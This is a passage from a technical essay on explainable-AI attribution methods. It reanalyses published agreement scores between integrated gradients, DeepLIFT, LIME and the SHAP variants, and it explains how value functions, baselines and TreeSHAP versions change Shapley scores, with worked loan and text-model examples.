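| Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP | 0.471 | 0.091 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.391 | 0.173 |
| LIME and GradientSHAP | 0.383 | 0.144 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.332 | 0.076 |
| LIME and DeepSHAP | 0.310 | 0.061 |

The two pairs with the highest agreement each consist of a method and its own SHAP variant, so Neely and colleagues call their agreement unsurprising. On DistilBERT, every other pair agrees far less.

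On the BiLSTM, the separation is less clean. For SST-2, DeepLIFT agreed with integrated gradients (0.868) almost as well as with DeepSHAP (0.873), so one could not tell from these scores alone that DeepSHAP reuses DeepLIFT's code. For SNLI, DeepLIFT's agreement with integrated gradients was only 0.246, against 0.579 with DeepSHAP.

### The average with and without the relatives

The same team's earlier workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), reports an average tau of 0.268 between methods, excluding the two pairs of related methods as "biased by algorithmic similarity". The published values are enough to calculate the average under other exclusion rules.

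Across all ten pairs, agreement averages 0.496 for the BiLSTM (column total 4.959) and 0.186 for DistilBERT (column total 1.864). The average over both models is 0.341.

Removing the top two rows, which pair related methods, leaves eight pairs with totals of 3.425 and 0.870. Dividing by eight gives means of 0.428 and 0.109. Their average is 0.268, which matches the workshop paper's figure.

**Families first.** This rule treats integrated gradients and GradientSHAP as one family, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as another, and LIME as a third. Averaging within each pair of families leaves three numbers per model:

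| Pair of families | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME and the integrated-gradients family | (0.391 + 0.383)/2 = 0.387 | (0.173 + 0.144)/2 = 0.158 |
| LIME and the DeepLIFT family | (0.332 + 0.310)/2 = 0.321 | (0.076 + 0.061)/2 = 0.068 |
| The integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT families | (0.527 + 0.471 + 0.535 + 0.475)/4 = 0.502 | (0.113 + 0.091 + 0.119 + 0.093)/4 = 0.104 |
| Average | 0.403 | 0.110 |

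The average over both models is 0.257.

Including the relatives therefore raises the average by about a quarter, from 0.268 to 0.341. The absolute increase is similar for the two models, 0.07 for the BiLSTM and 0.08 for DistilBERT. But DistilBERT starts from a much lower level, so its average rises by 71%, compared with 16% for the BiLSTM. The most extreme case is DistilBERT on the Quora questions, where two of the ten pairs raise the average from 0.06 to 0.16.

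The size of the increase follows from a simple identity. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs are relatives, then

$$\bar\tau_{\text{all}} = \bar\tau_{\text{other}} + p\,(\bar\tau_{\text{related}} - \bar\tau_{\text{other}}).$$

Here $p$, the share of pairs that are related, is 0.2. On DistilBERT, agreement averages 0.497 for related pairs and 0.109 for the others, so the related pairs raise the overall average by 0.2 × 0.388 = 0.078. A study with five variants of integrated gradients and five of DeepLIFT would have 20 related pairs out of 45. At the same agreement levels, its overall average would be 0.28, more than twice the average for unrelated pairs.

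Dropping the related pairs doesn't fully remove the double counting, because four of the eight remaining pairs compare the integrated-gradients family with the DeepLIFT family. The other four involve LIME. Averaging within each pair of families first, and then across the three results, reduces the weight of the comparison between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT from half to a third. On the BiLSTM, that comparison shows the highest agreement of the three, so the average falls from 0.428 to 0.403. On DistilBERT, the change is negligible.

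The result also depends on how the methods are grouped into families. DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients on many networks (see the previous section), so one could reasonably put all four methods in one family. That would leave only the comparison with LIME between families, and the average would drop to 0.354 for the BiLSTM, 0.113 for DistilBERT and 0.234 overall.

### Why integrated gradients and GradientSHAP reach only 0.48 on DistilBERT

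With one fixed baseline, GradientSHAP is a sampling estimate of integrated gradients, so their tau should approach 1 as the number of samples grows. Tau ranged from 0.65 on SNLI to 0.97 on SST-2 for the BiLSTM, but never exceeded 0.55 for DistilBERT. Two likely reasons are too few samples and different baselines.

Neely and colleagues used the implementations in Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models. In Captum's source code, GradientSHAP defaults to five samples. The paper specifies 1,000 samples for LIME, but neither it nor the README of the study's code repository, *Court of XAI*, gives a number for GradientSHAP. If the team kept the default, each GradientSHAP score is an average of five gradients.

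With five samples, GradientSHAP can rank the loan model's features in the wrong order. When the empty applicant is the only baseline, a random point on the line lies below the ceiling 80% of the time. If $k$ of the five sampled points lie below it, income scores $3k/5$, savings score $2k/5$ and debt scores −1. The exact scores are 2.4, 1.6 and −1, so the correct order by size is income, savings, debt. GradientSHAP reproduces this order when $k$ is at least 3, which happens in 94% of runs. In the other 6%, debt ranks above savings and sometimes above income too.

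Two runs of GradientSHAP with different seeds give the same order as each other only 89% of the time, because both runs can go wrong. So self-agreement is lower than agreement with the exact answer. For ordinary correlations the relation is precise. If the exact scores have variance $V$ across tokens and the sampling noise adds an independent variance $N$, then

$$\text{correlation of two runs} = \frac{V}{V+N}, \qquad \text{correlation of one run with the exact scores} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}}.$$

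If two methods have self-agreements $s_A$ and $s_B$ and independent noise, their expected correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{s_A s_B}$. Two methods that estimate the same quantity will reach this limit, which is below 1 if either method is noisy. Integrated gradients uses no random numbers, so its self-agreement is 1, and its expected correlation with GradientSHAP cannot exceed $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the self-agreement of GradientSHAP.

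The paper doesn't report $s$, but we can calculate what it would be if sampling noise explained the whole gap between GradientSHAP and integrated gradients. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a tau of $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$, so the tau of 0.48 on DistilBERT corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. GradientSHAP's correlation with its own rerun would then be 0.68² = 0.46, or a tau of about 0.31. The same calculation gives a self-agreement of 0.75 for the BiLSTM. If the scores came from five samples, using 50 would raise the tau with integrated gradients on DistilBERT to about 0.79, and using 500 would raise it to about 0.93. These figures are rough, but anyone with the models could check them by running GradientSHAP twice. A self-agreement well above 0.31 on DistilBERT would mean that something other than sampling separates the two methods.

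There are signs that something offsets the effect of noise in GradientSHAP. On the same assumptions, that noise should also weaken its agreement with every other method by about a third. GradientSHAP does agree less with LIME than integrated gradients does (0.144 against 0.173), but it agrees slightly more with DeepLIFT (0.119 against 0.113) and about equally with DeepSHAP. The evidence is weak because correlations this small could come from something as trivial as all the methods ranking punctuation low.

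The agreement between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP is a better clue. According to Captum's *Algorithms Comparison Matrix*, its DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over a set of baselines and supports only the Rescale rule. This involves no sampling once the baselines are chosen. Neely and colleagues state that they used the padding token, a blank that fills up short texts, as the baseline "where applicable". If DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP had both used only that baseline, their scores would have been identical, with a tau of 1. Tau was 0.71 on the BiLSTM and 0.52 on DistilBERT, so either the baselines differed or something else did, such as random dropout left on in the network.

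If DeepSHAP received a varied set of baselines, GradientSHAP probably did too. In that case it was estimating a different quantity from integrated gradients, and taking more samples would not bring the tau to 1. Most likely, sampling error and this difference both lowered the tau, but the published settings aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

Ranking every token also lowers tau. In one example from Neely and colleagues, the review "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlight "technically", yet the average tau between them is 0.01, because tau gives the order of the unimportant words as much weight as the order of the important ones. This can't be the main explanation for the low values across the whole dataset, because Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with the Pearson correlation, which compares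 the scores themselves and depends mostly on the large ones.

### The same relatives on tables, images and other text

Krishna and colleagues took more care over sampling noise. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. For tabular data, this meant 3,000 samples for LIME and 1,500 for SmoothGrad. One of their datasets, COMPAS, uses only seven features to describe each American criminal defendant, so KernelSHAP could use all 128 feature subsets and return exact Shapley values.

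On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, under every measure and for both models that have gradients. The other four pairings of these methods, such as the gradient with integrated gradients, consistently agreed less. All four methods use the model's gradients, so sharing that computation isn't enough to make two methods agree. The methods in each agreeing pair also treat the input the same way, since gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the input, while the gradient and SmoothGrad don't.

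For one of their models, a logistic regression, this pattern follows from algebra. The model is $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function, so its gradient at any point is a positive multiple of the weights $w$. SmoothGrad averages such gradients, so it ranks the features by $w_i$, as the gradient itself does. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input and integrated gradients both rank them by $w_ix_i$. The two methods in each pair therefore agree perfectly on any data, and their agreement is no evidence that the explanations are right.

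The neural network has ReLU hidden layers, so only its biases can make gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline rank features differently. Even so, agreement varies a good deal around the average. On the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, including at least one of the two strongly agreeing pairs, had a negative rank correlation for several defendants.

Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP can vary with the data. On images, Krishna and colleagues gave both methods the same features, regions taken from hand-drawn outlines of objects, and found a rank correlation of 0.898. Both methods also switched regions off in the same way. But such outlines usually divide an image into only a few regions, and two methods can easily rank a short list alike. LIME and the Shapley value also ranked the loan applicant's three features in the same order, although their scores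 differed.

On news articles, LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.273, while KernelSHAP's was 0.113. If the two methods were near-copies, these averages would be nearly equal. Their correlation with each other counts equally in both averages, so the difference comes from the four gradient methods, with which LIME's correlation was 0.2 higher on average. Treating LIME and KernelSHAP as one method because of the image result would therefore be a mistake for text.

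Krishna and colleagues also found almost no agreement between two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, when they compared them pixel by pixel on the same images. The rank correlation was 0.001.

The strongest counterexample comes from DistilBERT. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, applied six methods to the model on a version of the SNLI sentence pairs. LIME and Partition SHAP, which both remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes, agreed most. Every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was in the group with the lowest agreement, even the pair of those two methods. Krishna and colleagues had found that pair among the most consistent on tabular data. The identity between the two methods does not hold in transformers such as DistilBERT because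 of their attention layers.

Kamp and colleagues measured agreement on the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. For each token that at least one method selected, they computed the share of methods that selected it, then averaged these shares. For two methods with $m$ tokens in common, the average is $k/(2k-m)$. It is 1 for identical lists and 0.5 for lists with no tokens in common, so its values look high compared with tau values.

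Agreement also depended on $k$, and rose with larger $k$ in the middle and lowest groups. When Kamp and colleagues let $k$ vary with the number of peaks in each attribution, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed better with the other methods. Part of the measured disagreement between methods therefore came from using the same $k$ for every attribution.

### Shared baselines against a shared core

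Koenen and Wright group the methods mainly by how they measure an effect and less by whose code they reuse. The first group, the gradient and SmoothGrad, measures sensitivity to small changes. The second contains gradient × input and LRP, whose baseline is fixed implicitly, usually at zero. In the third, which includes integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the user chooses a baseline. The fourth contains GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, which average over many baselines. This puts integrated gradients with DeepLIFT rather than with GradientSHAP, its own SHAP variant.

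They argue that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. To test this on COMPAS, they trained a network to predict reoffending and compared the methods in two ways. The methods disagreed under the usual comparison, which looks at how each method ranks the features for one defendant, as Krishna and colleagues had found. But when they compared the methods' scores for one feature across all defendants, all the methods except the plain gradient ones correlated highly.

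A change of baseline can reverse the order of two features' scores on one input, even when each feature's scores under the two baselines correlate perfectly across inputs. For example, suppose a model adds two features whose averages are 0 and 2, and the input is (1, 2.5). The scores are 1 and 2.5 with a baseline of zero, but 1 and 0.5 with the average as the baseline, so the order reverses. Across many inputs, the first feature's score is the same under both baselines and the second's is always 2 lower under the average baseline, so the correlation is perfect for each feature.

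The COMPAS data are not an ideal test of the explanation. Koenen and Wright standardised the continuous variables, which moves their averages to zero, so a baseline of zero and a baseline of averages differ only in the categorical variables, such as sex.

Koenen and Wright also ran simulations, with 200 trained networks per setting. When features were standardised or one-hot encoded, most methods correlated well with the true effects, but the plain gradient methods and αβ-LRP did not. However, every simulated outcome was a sum of separate effects, one per feature. A feature's contribution in such a model is its effect at the input minus its effect at the baseline, regardless of the other features, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value must agree if they use the same baseline. Because the simulations left out the interactions between features that separate these two methods, they made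 the baseline look more important than it may be in practice. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they didn't study interactions.

The text data from Neely and colleagues allow a rough check, because four of their methods form a two-by-two grid. Two use the core calculation of integrated gradients and two use that of DeepLIFT, and each pair consists of a plain method and its SHAP version. If the treatment of baselines mattered most, the two plain methods should agree with each other, and so should the two SHAP versions. The averages of the published values are as follows.

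| What the two methods share | Pairs | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core calculation | Integrated gradients with GradientSHAP; DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP | 0.767 | 0.497 |
| Plain or SHAP version | Integrated gradients with DeepLIFT; GradientSHAP with DeepSHAP | 0.501 | 0.103 |
| Neither | Integrated gradients with DeepSHAP; DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP | 0.503 | 0.105 |

Tau is 0.26 higher on the BiLSTM and 0.39 higher on DistilBERT when two methods share the core computation. Sharing the version (SHAP or non-SHAP) makes no difference. This suggests that baselines are not the main cause of disagreement on these text models. However, the evidence would be weaker if the SHAP versions used baselines close to the padding token, or if GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP used different sets of baselines, and either may have happened.

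The 0.26 and 0.39 are also overestimates of the effect of shared code. Two methods with the same core usually also have nearly the same target quantity, so they would agree to some extent even if two teams had written them independently. None of these studies changes the computation while keeping the target, baseline and features fixed. Comparing KernelSHAP with a sampler that adds features in random orders would do this, since both estimate the same Shapley values but compute them differently. If they agreed as closely as their self-agreements permit, the shared target would be enough to explain their agreement.

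## Are the SHAP variants one method?

KernelSHAP and a random-order sampler should give the same scores with enough samples. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP also share the SHAP name, but their average tau on the text models of the previous section was only 0.284. An unqualified "SHAP" in a paper's list of methods could refer to any of these.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by their value function, which determines the quantity being estimated, and by how they avoid evaluating every subset of features. An algorithm can sample subsets, fit a regression to them, or use the structure of a tree or a neural network. When two algorithms share a value function, any difference between their scores is estimation error, but more computation won't remove a difference that comes from using different value functions.

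### A model that ignores one of two correlated features

Suppose a bank's model outputs an applicant's income and ignores savings. Income and savings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. For an applicant with income 1 and savings 2, the model outputs 1.

Under the interventional rule, setting the value of savings does not change the expected output, so savings add 0 and income adds 1, whichever comes first.

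Under the conditional rule, savings of 2 imply an expected income of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so $v(\{\text{savings}\}) = 1.6$. Savings therefore add 1.6 if they come first and 0 if they come second, for an average of 0.8. Income adds 1 if it comes first. If it comes second, it lowers the estimate from 1.6 to 1, a contribution of −0.6, so its average is 0.2.

| Value function | $v$(nothing) | $v$(income) | $v$(savings) | $v$(both) | Income's score | Savings' score |
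| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single baseline (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All three rows are exact Shapley values of the same model for the same applicant. Although the model never uses savings, the conditional values give savings four times the credit of income, reversing the order of the two features. If income and savings have correlation $\rho$, the conditional values are $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ for income and $\rho x_2/2$ for savings. They match the interventional values only when $\rho = 0$ or the applicant's savings are average.

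Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in American health survey data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index wasn't in the model, so its interventional value was zero. Its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with features the model uses.

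Which value is better depends on the question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected because the interventional value in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is how far the log-odds fall when a feature with coefficient $\beta_i$ moves from its value $x_i$ to its average $\mu_i$.

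They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional values did, because they give some credit to correlated genes that the model dropped. So someone explaining a bank's decision would usually want the interventional value, and someone looking for genes to test might want the conditional one.

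### Why the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle the choice

The usual argument for SHAP is that the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that satisfies a few reasonable axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that it is unique only for a given value function, so different value functions can give different attributions. The axioms also apply to the value function, not the model, so a feature that the model ignores can receive credit without violating them.

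In practice, the conditional rule covers several quantities. The most direct version averages the model's output over the training cases that match the known feature values. But if each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever feature is fixed first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all possible orders gives every feature the same score.

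Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to diabetes data that describe 442 patients by ten features. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional SHAP values gave credit to the other seven as well. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical. Averaging over patients with similar measurements avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

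Small differences in the marginal rule also change the scores. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2$, and the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If the missing features come from whole reference cases, the average output is 0.5, and each feature scores 0.25 for the input (1, 1). If each missing feature is drawn separately, the average output is 0.25, and each feature scores 0.375.

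Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline and prove a new uniqueness theorem for it, with axioms that do describe the model. But their theorem assumes the user has already picked a baseline, and that choice can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example in which being male scores 0 or −10 against a baseline of zeros, depending on which sex is coded as zero. They favour the interventional and conditional values, and argue that any method for measuring importance requires a choice about how to treat correlated features.

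The value function can be disputed even when features are independent and the interventional and conditional values therefore coincide. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes a model of two independent binary features that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. For the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ is enough to guarantee the output, yet $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.25. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and propose replacements, which would add to the number of different quantities called SHAP.

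### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes attributions for decision trees and tree ensembles. Its interventional version gives exact interventional Shapley values for a chosen background set of reference cases. The path-dependent version needs no background set. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

Suppose a bank approves a loan (output 1) only if income and savings are both high. In its data, 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only high income and 10% have only high savings. Tree A splits on income first, then on savings if income is high. Tree B splits on savings first. The two trees make the same decision for every applicant.

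For an applicant with both, path-dependent TreeSHAP on Tree A works as follows:

- With nothing known, the expected output is 0.4.
- With only income known, the applicant goes to the high-income branch, where 80% of the training cases have high savings. The expected output is 0.8.
- With only savings known, half the weight goes down each branch of the income split. Only one branch can lead to approval, so the expected output is 0.5.

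Income's score is the average of 0.8 − 0.4 and 1 − 0.5, or 0.45, and savings get 0.15. On Tree B, income gets 0.15 and savings get 0.45. The exact interventional and conditional values are both 0.3 for each feature on both trees.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions but for which path-dependent TreeSHAP gives one feature scores of opposite sign. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that this can happen because path-dependent scores depend on the structure of the trained trees, while interventional scores depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. The `feature_perturbation` setting selects the version, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "TreeSHAP".

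Papers disagree about whether the path-dependent version assumes that features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classifies it as conditional and free of that assumption, while *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) criticises it for making the assumption. The loan example shows that both are partly right. On Tree A, known income changes the weights at the savings split below it, as the conditional rule requires. Known savings don't change the weights at the income split above, so the method gives an expected output of 0.5 instead of the correct conditional value of 0.8.

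In practice, the difference may be small. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) reports that the two versions' results differed much less from each other than from those of a third method, Eject. One possible reason is that ensembles contain trees with different split orders. TreeSHAP averages its scores over the trees just as the ensemble averages their predictions, so an ensemble of Tree A and Tree B would get the correct 0.3 for each feature.

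### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Tau between GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP averaged 0.284 but varied widely. On the BiLSTM, it was 0.81 for the short film reviews of SST-2 and 0.22 for the sentence pairs of SNLI. On DistilBERT, it never exceeded 0.18. *Order in the Court* concludes that one should not assume the two methods are interchangeable.

Using more samples would not make the SHAP variants one method. GradientSHAP estimates integrated gradients averaged over baselines, which generally differ from Shapley values. DeepSHAP aims to estimate interventional Shapley values, but it divides credit one layer at a time, and the result depends on how the network's calculation is structured.

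Sundararajan and Najmi show that the original form of DeepSHAP can give different scores for the same function, depending on how the network computes it. Their example is $x_1x_2x_3$, where every feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network computes $x_1x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and splits the other half between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network computes $x_2x_3$ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The true Shapley value is 1/3 for each feature. GradientSHAP also converges to 1/3 here, although it does not converge to the Shapley values for $x_1^2x_2$.

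### Four pairs of Shapley methods on chemical data

In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) tested several Shapley methods on models that predict whether a compound acts on a given protein. They used ten proteins, each with more than 1,000 known active compounds and an equal number of randomly chosen compounds presumed inactive. They represented each compound's structure as a string of 2,048 bits. All the models were highly accurate.

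For each type of model, they compared KernelSHAP, which works on any model, with a method designed for that type:

| Model | Specialised method | What it computes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | Interventional TreeSHAP | Exact interventional Shapley values |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | DeepSHAP | A layer-by-layer approximation |
| Support vector machine (SVM), radial basis function kernel | SVERAD | Exact Shapley values for this kind of SVM |
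| SVM, Tanimoto kernel | SVETA | Exact Shapley values for this kind of SVM |

KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 on the random forest. None of the other three pairs agreed well. On the SVMs, fewer than 20% of the features accounted for 90% of KernelSHAP's total attribution, compared with about 60% of the features for SVERAD and SVETA.

Lamens and Bajorath suggest that random sampling and poor convergence may explain the differences, but their SVM results suggest another cause. KernelSHAP's scores for the two SVMs had a correlation of 0.94, even though the models used different kernels. If the sampling errors were independent, repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same model would have a correlation of about 0.94 or higher for at least one of the SVMs, and nearly as high for the other. Noise that small can't explain poor agreement with an exact method. The two KernelSHAP runs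 could have shared a bias, for example from the penalty that some versions add to the regression, but KernelSHAP and the exact method were probably also estimating different quantities.

SVETA and TreeSHAP probably differ in the output they explain. According to *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, SVETA divides up a compound's distance from the SVM's decision boundary, while TreeSHAP divides up the predicted probability. The choice of scale changes Shapley values, an issue that *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises for logistic models. Suppose two features add 4 and 2 to the log-odds, starting from even odds. Their Shapley values are 4 and 2 on the log-odds scale but about 0.30 and 0.20 on the probability scale, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

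The methods may also handle missing features differently. The SHAP methods fill them in from training compounds. SVETA and SVERAD are named after the similarity that an SVM's kernel computes between compounds, so they may leave a missing feature out of that calculation.

The poor agreement on the neural network is harder to explain, because KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP are both meant to estimate the same quantity. DeepSHAP's approximation, KernelSHAP's sampling error and a difference in output scale could all have contributed. Rerunning KernelSHAP with a new seed would measure the sampling error directly.

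### Estimators that converge

KernelSHAP agreed with interventional TreeSHAP because both estimate the same quantity. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but standard KernelSHAP draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones, so it estimates interventional values. If sampling noise were the only reason its correlation with the exact scores was 0.97 rather than 1, the correlation between two independent runs of it would be 0.97², or 0.94.

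Permutation sampling should converge to the same values. The first loan applicant's income has a Shapley value of 2.5, and each random order gives either 3 or 2. The average over $m$ random orders therefore has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.05 for 100 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse removes the error, because income comes before savings in exactly one of the two.

Chen, Covert and colleagues tested convergence on larger models, each an ensemble of 100 trees. They used one input and one baseline per dataset so that interventional TreeSHAP could compute the exact Shapley values. They measured how the error of KernelSHAP, two kinds of permutation sampling and a fourth sampling method changed as the number of samples grew. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement converged fastest. On the dataset with 280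 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better. All of these estimators converge to the same values, so the results rank them by how quickly they converge.

Some methods without SHAP in their names belong to this group. IME, which dates from 2010, estimates interventional Shapley values from random orderings of the features. Partition SHAP, despite its name, uses Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but take account of how the features are grouped. It agreed closely with LIME in the study by Kamp and colleagues.

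KernelSHAP, permutation sampling, interventional TreeSHAP and exact calculation all estimate the same quantity, provided they explain the same output and use the same features and background set. DeepSHAP also estimates this quantity, but with a bias that more samples don't remove, so it can't replace the others unless it has been checked on the model in question. The remaining SHAP variants generally estimate other quantities.

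| Method | Quantity | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact calculation over all subsets | Interventional Shapley value | None |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Interventional Shapley value | None |
| KernelSHAP | Interventional Shapley value | Sampling error, plus bias if the regression has a penalty |
| Permutation sampling, IME | Interventional Shapley value | Sampling error |
| DeepSHAP | Interventional Shapley value | Bias from the layer-by-layer calculation |
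| KernelSHAP with a fitted conditional distribution | Conditional Shapley value | Sampling error and errors in the fitted distribution |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Nominally the conditional Shapley value | Bias that depends on the order of the splits |
| GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients averaged over baselines | Sampling error |
| Partition SHAP | Owen value | Depends on the implementation |
| SVETA | Shapley value of the distance from an SVM's decision boundary | None |

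## What can agreement between methods show?

Practitioners treat agreement as evidence. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom run several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 said the set of top features was the most critical information they get from an explanation. One accepted that the scores would differ between methods but wanted the methods to support the same conclusions.

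When explanations conflict, few people have a principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose to rely on KernelSHAP two thirds of the time. In 86% of the responses overall, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Agreement spares people this choice, but it should reassure them only if the methods rarely make the same mistake.

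### Agreement as a test of quality

Some researchers have used agreement to grade methods. Neely and colleagues trace the practice to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace compared a BiLSTM's attention weights with gradient × input and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. The resulting word rankings correlated weakly, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights don't explain predictions. Other teams then treated a higher correlation as progress. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), for example, modified a BiLSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with integrated gradients, and offered this as evidence of a more faithful explanation.

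Neely and colleagues object that the test assumes one ideal ranking that every good method approaches. A ranking describes only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. The loan applicant's income had the same problem, since 0, 2 and 2.5 were all correct answers to different questions.

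The averages in *Order in the Court* point to another problem. On DistilBERT, attention had an average tau of 0.166 with the five attribution methods. That lies between the two averages for those methods with one another, 0.109 without the pairs of relatives and 0.186 with them. The result of the test therefore depends on whether GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP count as separate methods, which has nothing to do with attention. (On the BiLSTM, attention scored 0.181, well below the others' average under either count.)

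Low agreement does carry some information. If two sets of scores have a correlation of $r$ with each other, they can't both have a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

with the same ideal. This follows from geometry, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the best place for the ideal is halfway between the two methods. A tau of 0.109 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so at least one of two such methods has a correlation of 0.76 or less with any ideal they share.

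Two methods can correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with the truth. Agreement therefore can't establish that both methods are accurate about the same thing without further assumptions, although disagreement can refute that claim.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, defend consensus more modestly, as a sanity check. If the methods agree, it matters less which one the analyst chose, and the explanation a customer receives is less arbitrary. This holds even if all the methods are wrong. A stronger defence must assume that each method is usually right and that the methods err independently. Under those assumptions, agreement is very good evidence that the explanation is right.

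### What an agreement is worth

Suppose a model has ten features, and each of two methods picks the most important one with probability 0.7. When a method errs, it is equally likely to pick any of the other nine, so it picks each wrong feature with probability 0.3/9, or 1/30.

Suppose two methods each pick the right feature out of ten with probability 0.7, and each of the nine wrong features with probability 1/30. If the methods are independent, both are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both pick the same wrong feature with probability 9 × (1/30)² = 0.01. They therefore agree half the time, and when they agree, they are right in 0.49/0.50 = 98% of cases.

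Now suppose the second method copies the first in a fraction $c$ of cases and is independent in the rest. Copying reproduces right and wrong picks alike, so

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.49 + 0.21c}{0.50 + 0.50c}.$$

| How often the second method copies | How often they agree | How often an agreed pick is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 50% | 98% |
| One time in ten | 55% | 93% |
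| Half the time | 75% | 79% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

As copying increases, the methods agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that their pick is right. Even if the second method copies only one time in ten, the chance that an agreed pick is wrong rises from 2% to 7%.

A third independent method that made the same pick would raise the 98% to 99.9%. Adding any number of methods that always copied one of the first two would leave it at 98%.

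These figures also depend on how the errors are spread. Suppose two independent methods are each right 70% of the time, and every error lands on the same wrong feature, perhaps one that correlates closely with the right one. Both methods then pick the right feature 49% of the time and the wrong one 9% of the time, so an agreed pick is right in only 0.49/0.58 = 84% of cases. The methods share this error because the model or the data makes it likely, not because one method influences the other. If the methods pick at random, with an accuracy of 10%, an agreed pick is also right 10% of the time, so agreement adds no information.

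The more often the second method copies the first, the less often their picks differ, but they differ only when the methods worked independently. How often each method is right when they disagree therefore doesn't depend on how often the second one copies, as long as it doesn't always copy. Each is right in 42% of disagreements, and neither is right in the remaining 16%.

### Correlated answers and correlated errors

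Two good methods agree when they are both right, so we can't estimate the amount of copying from how often two methods agree.

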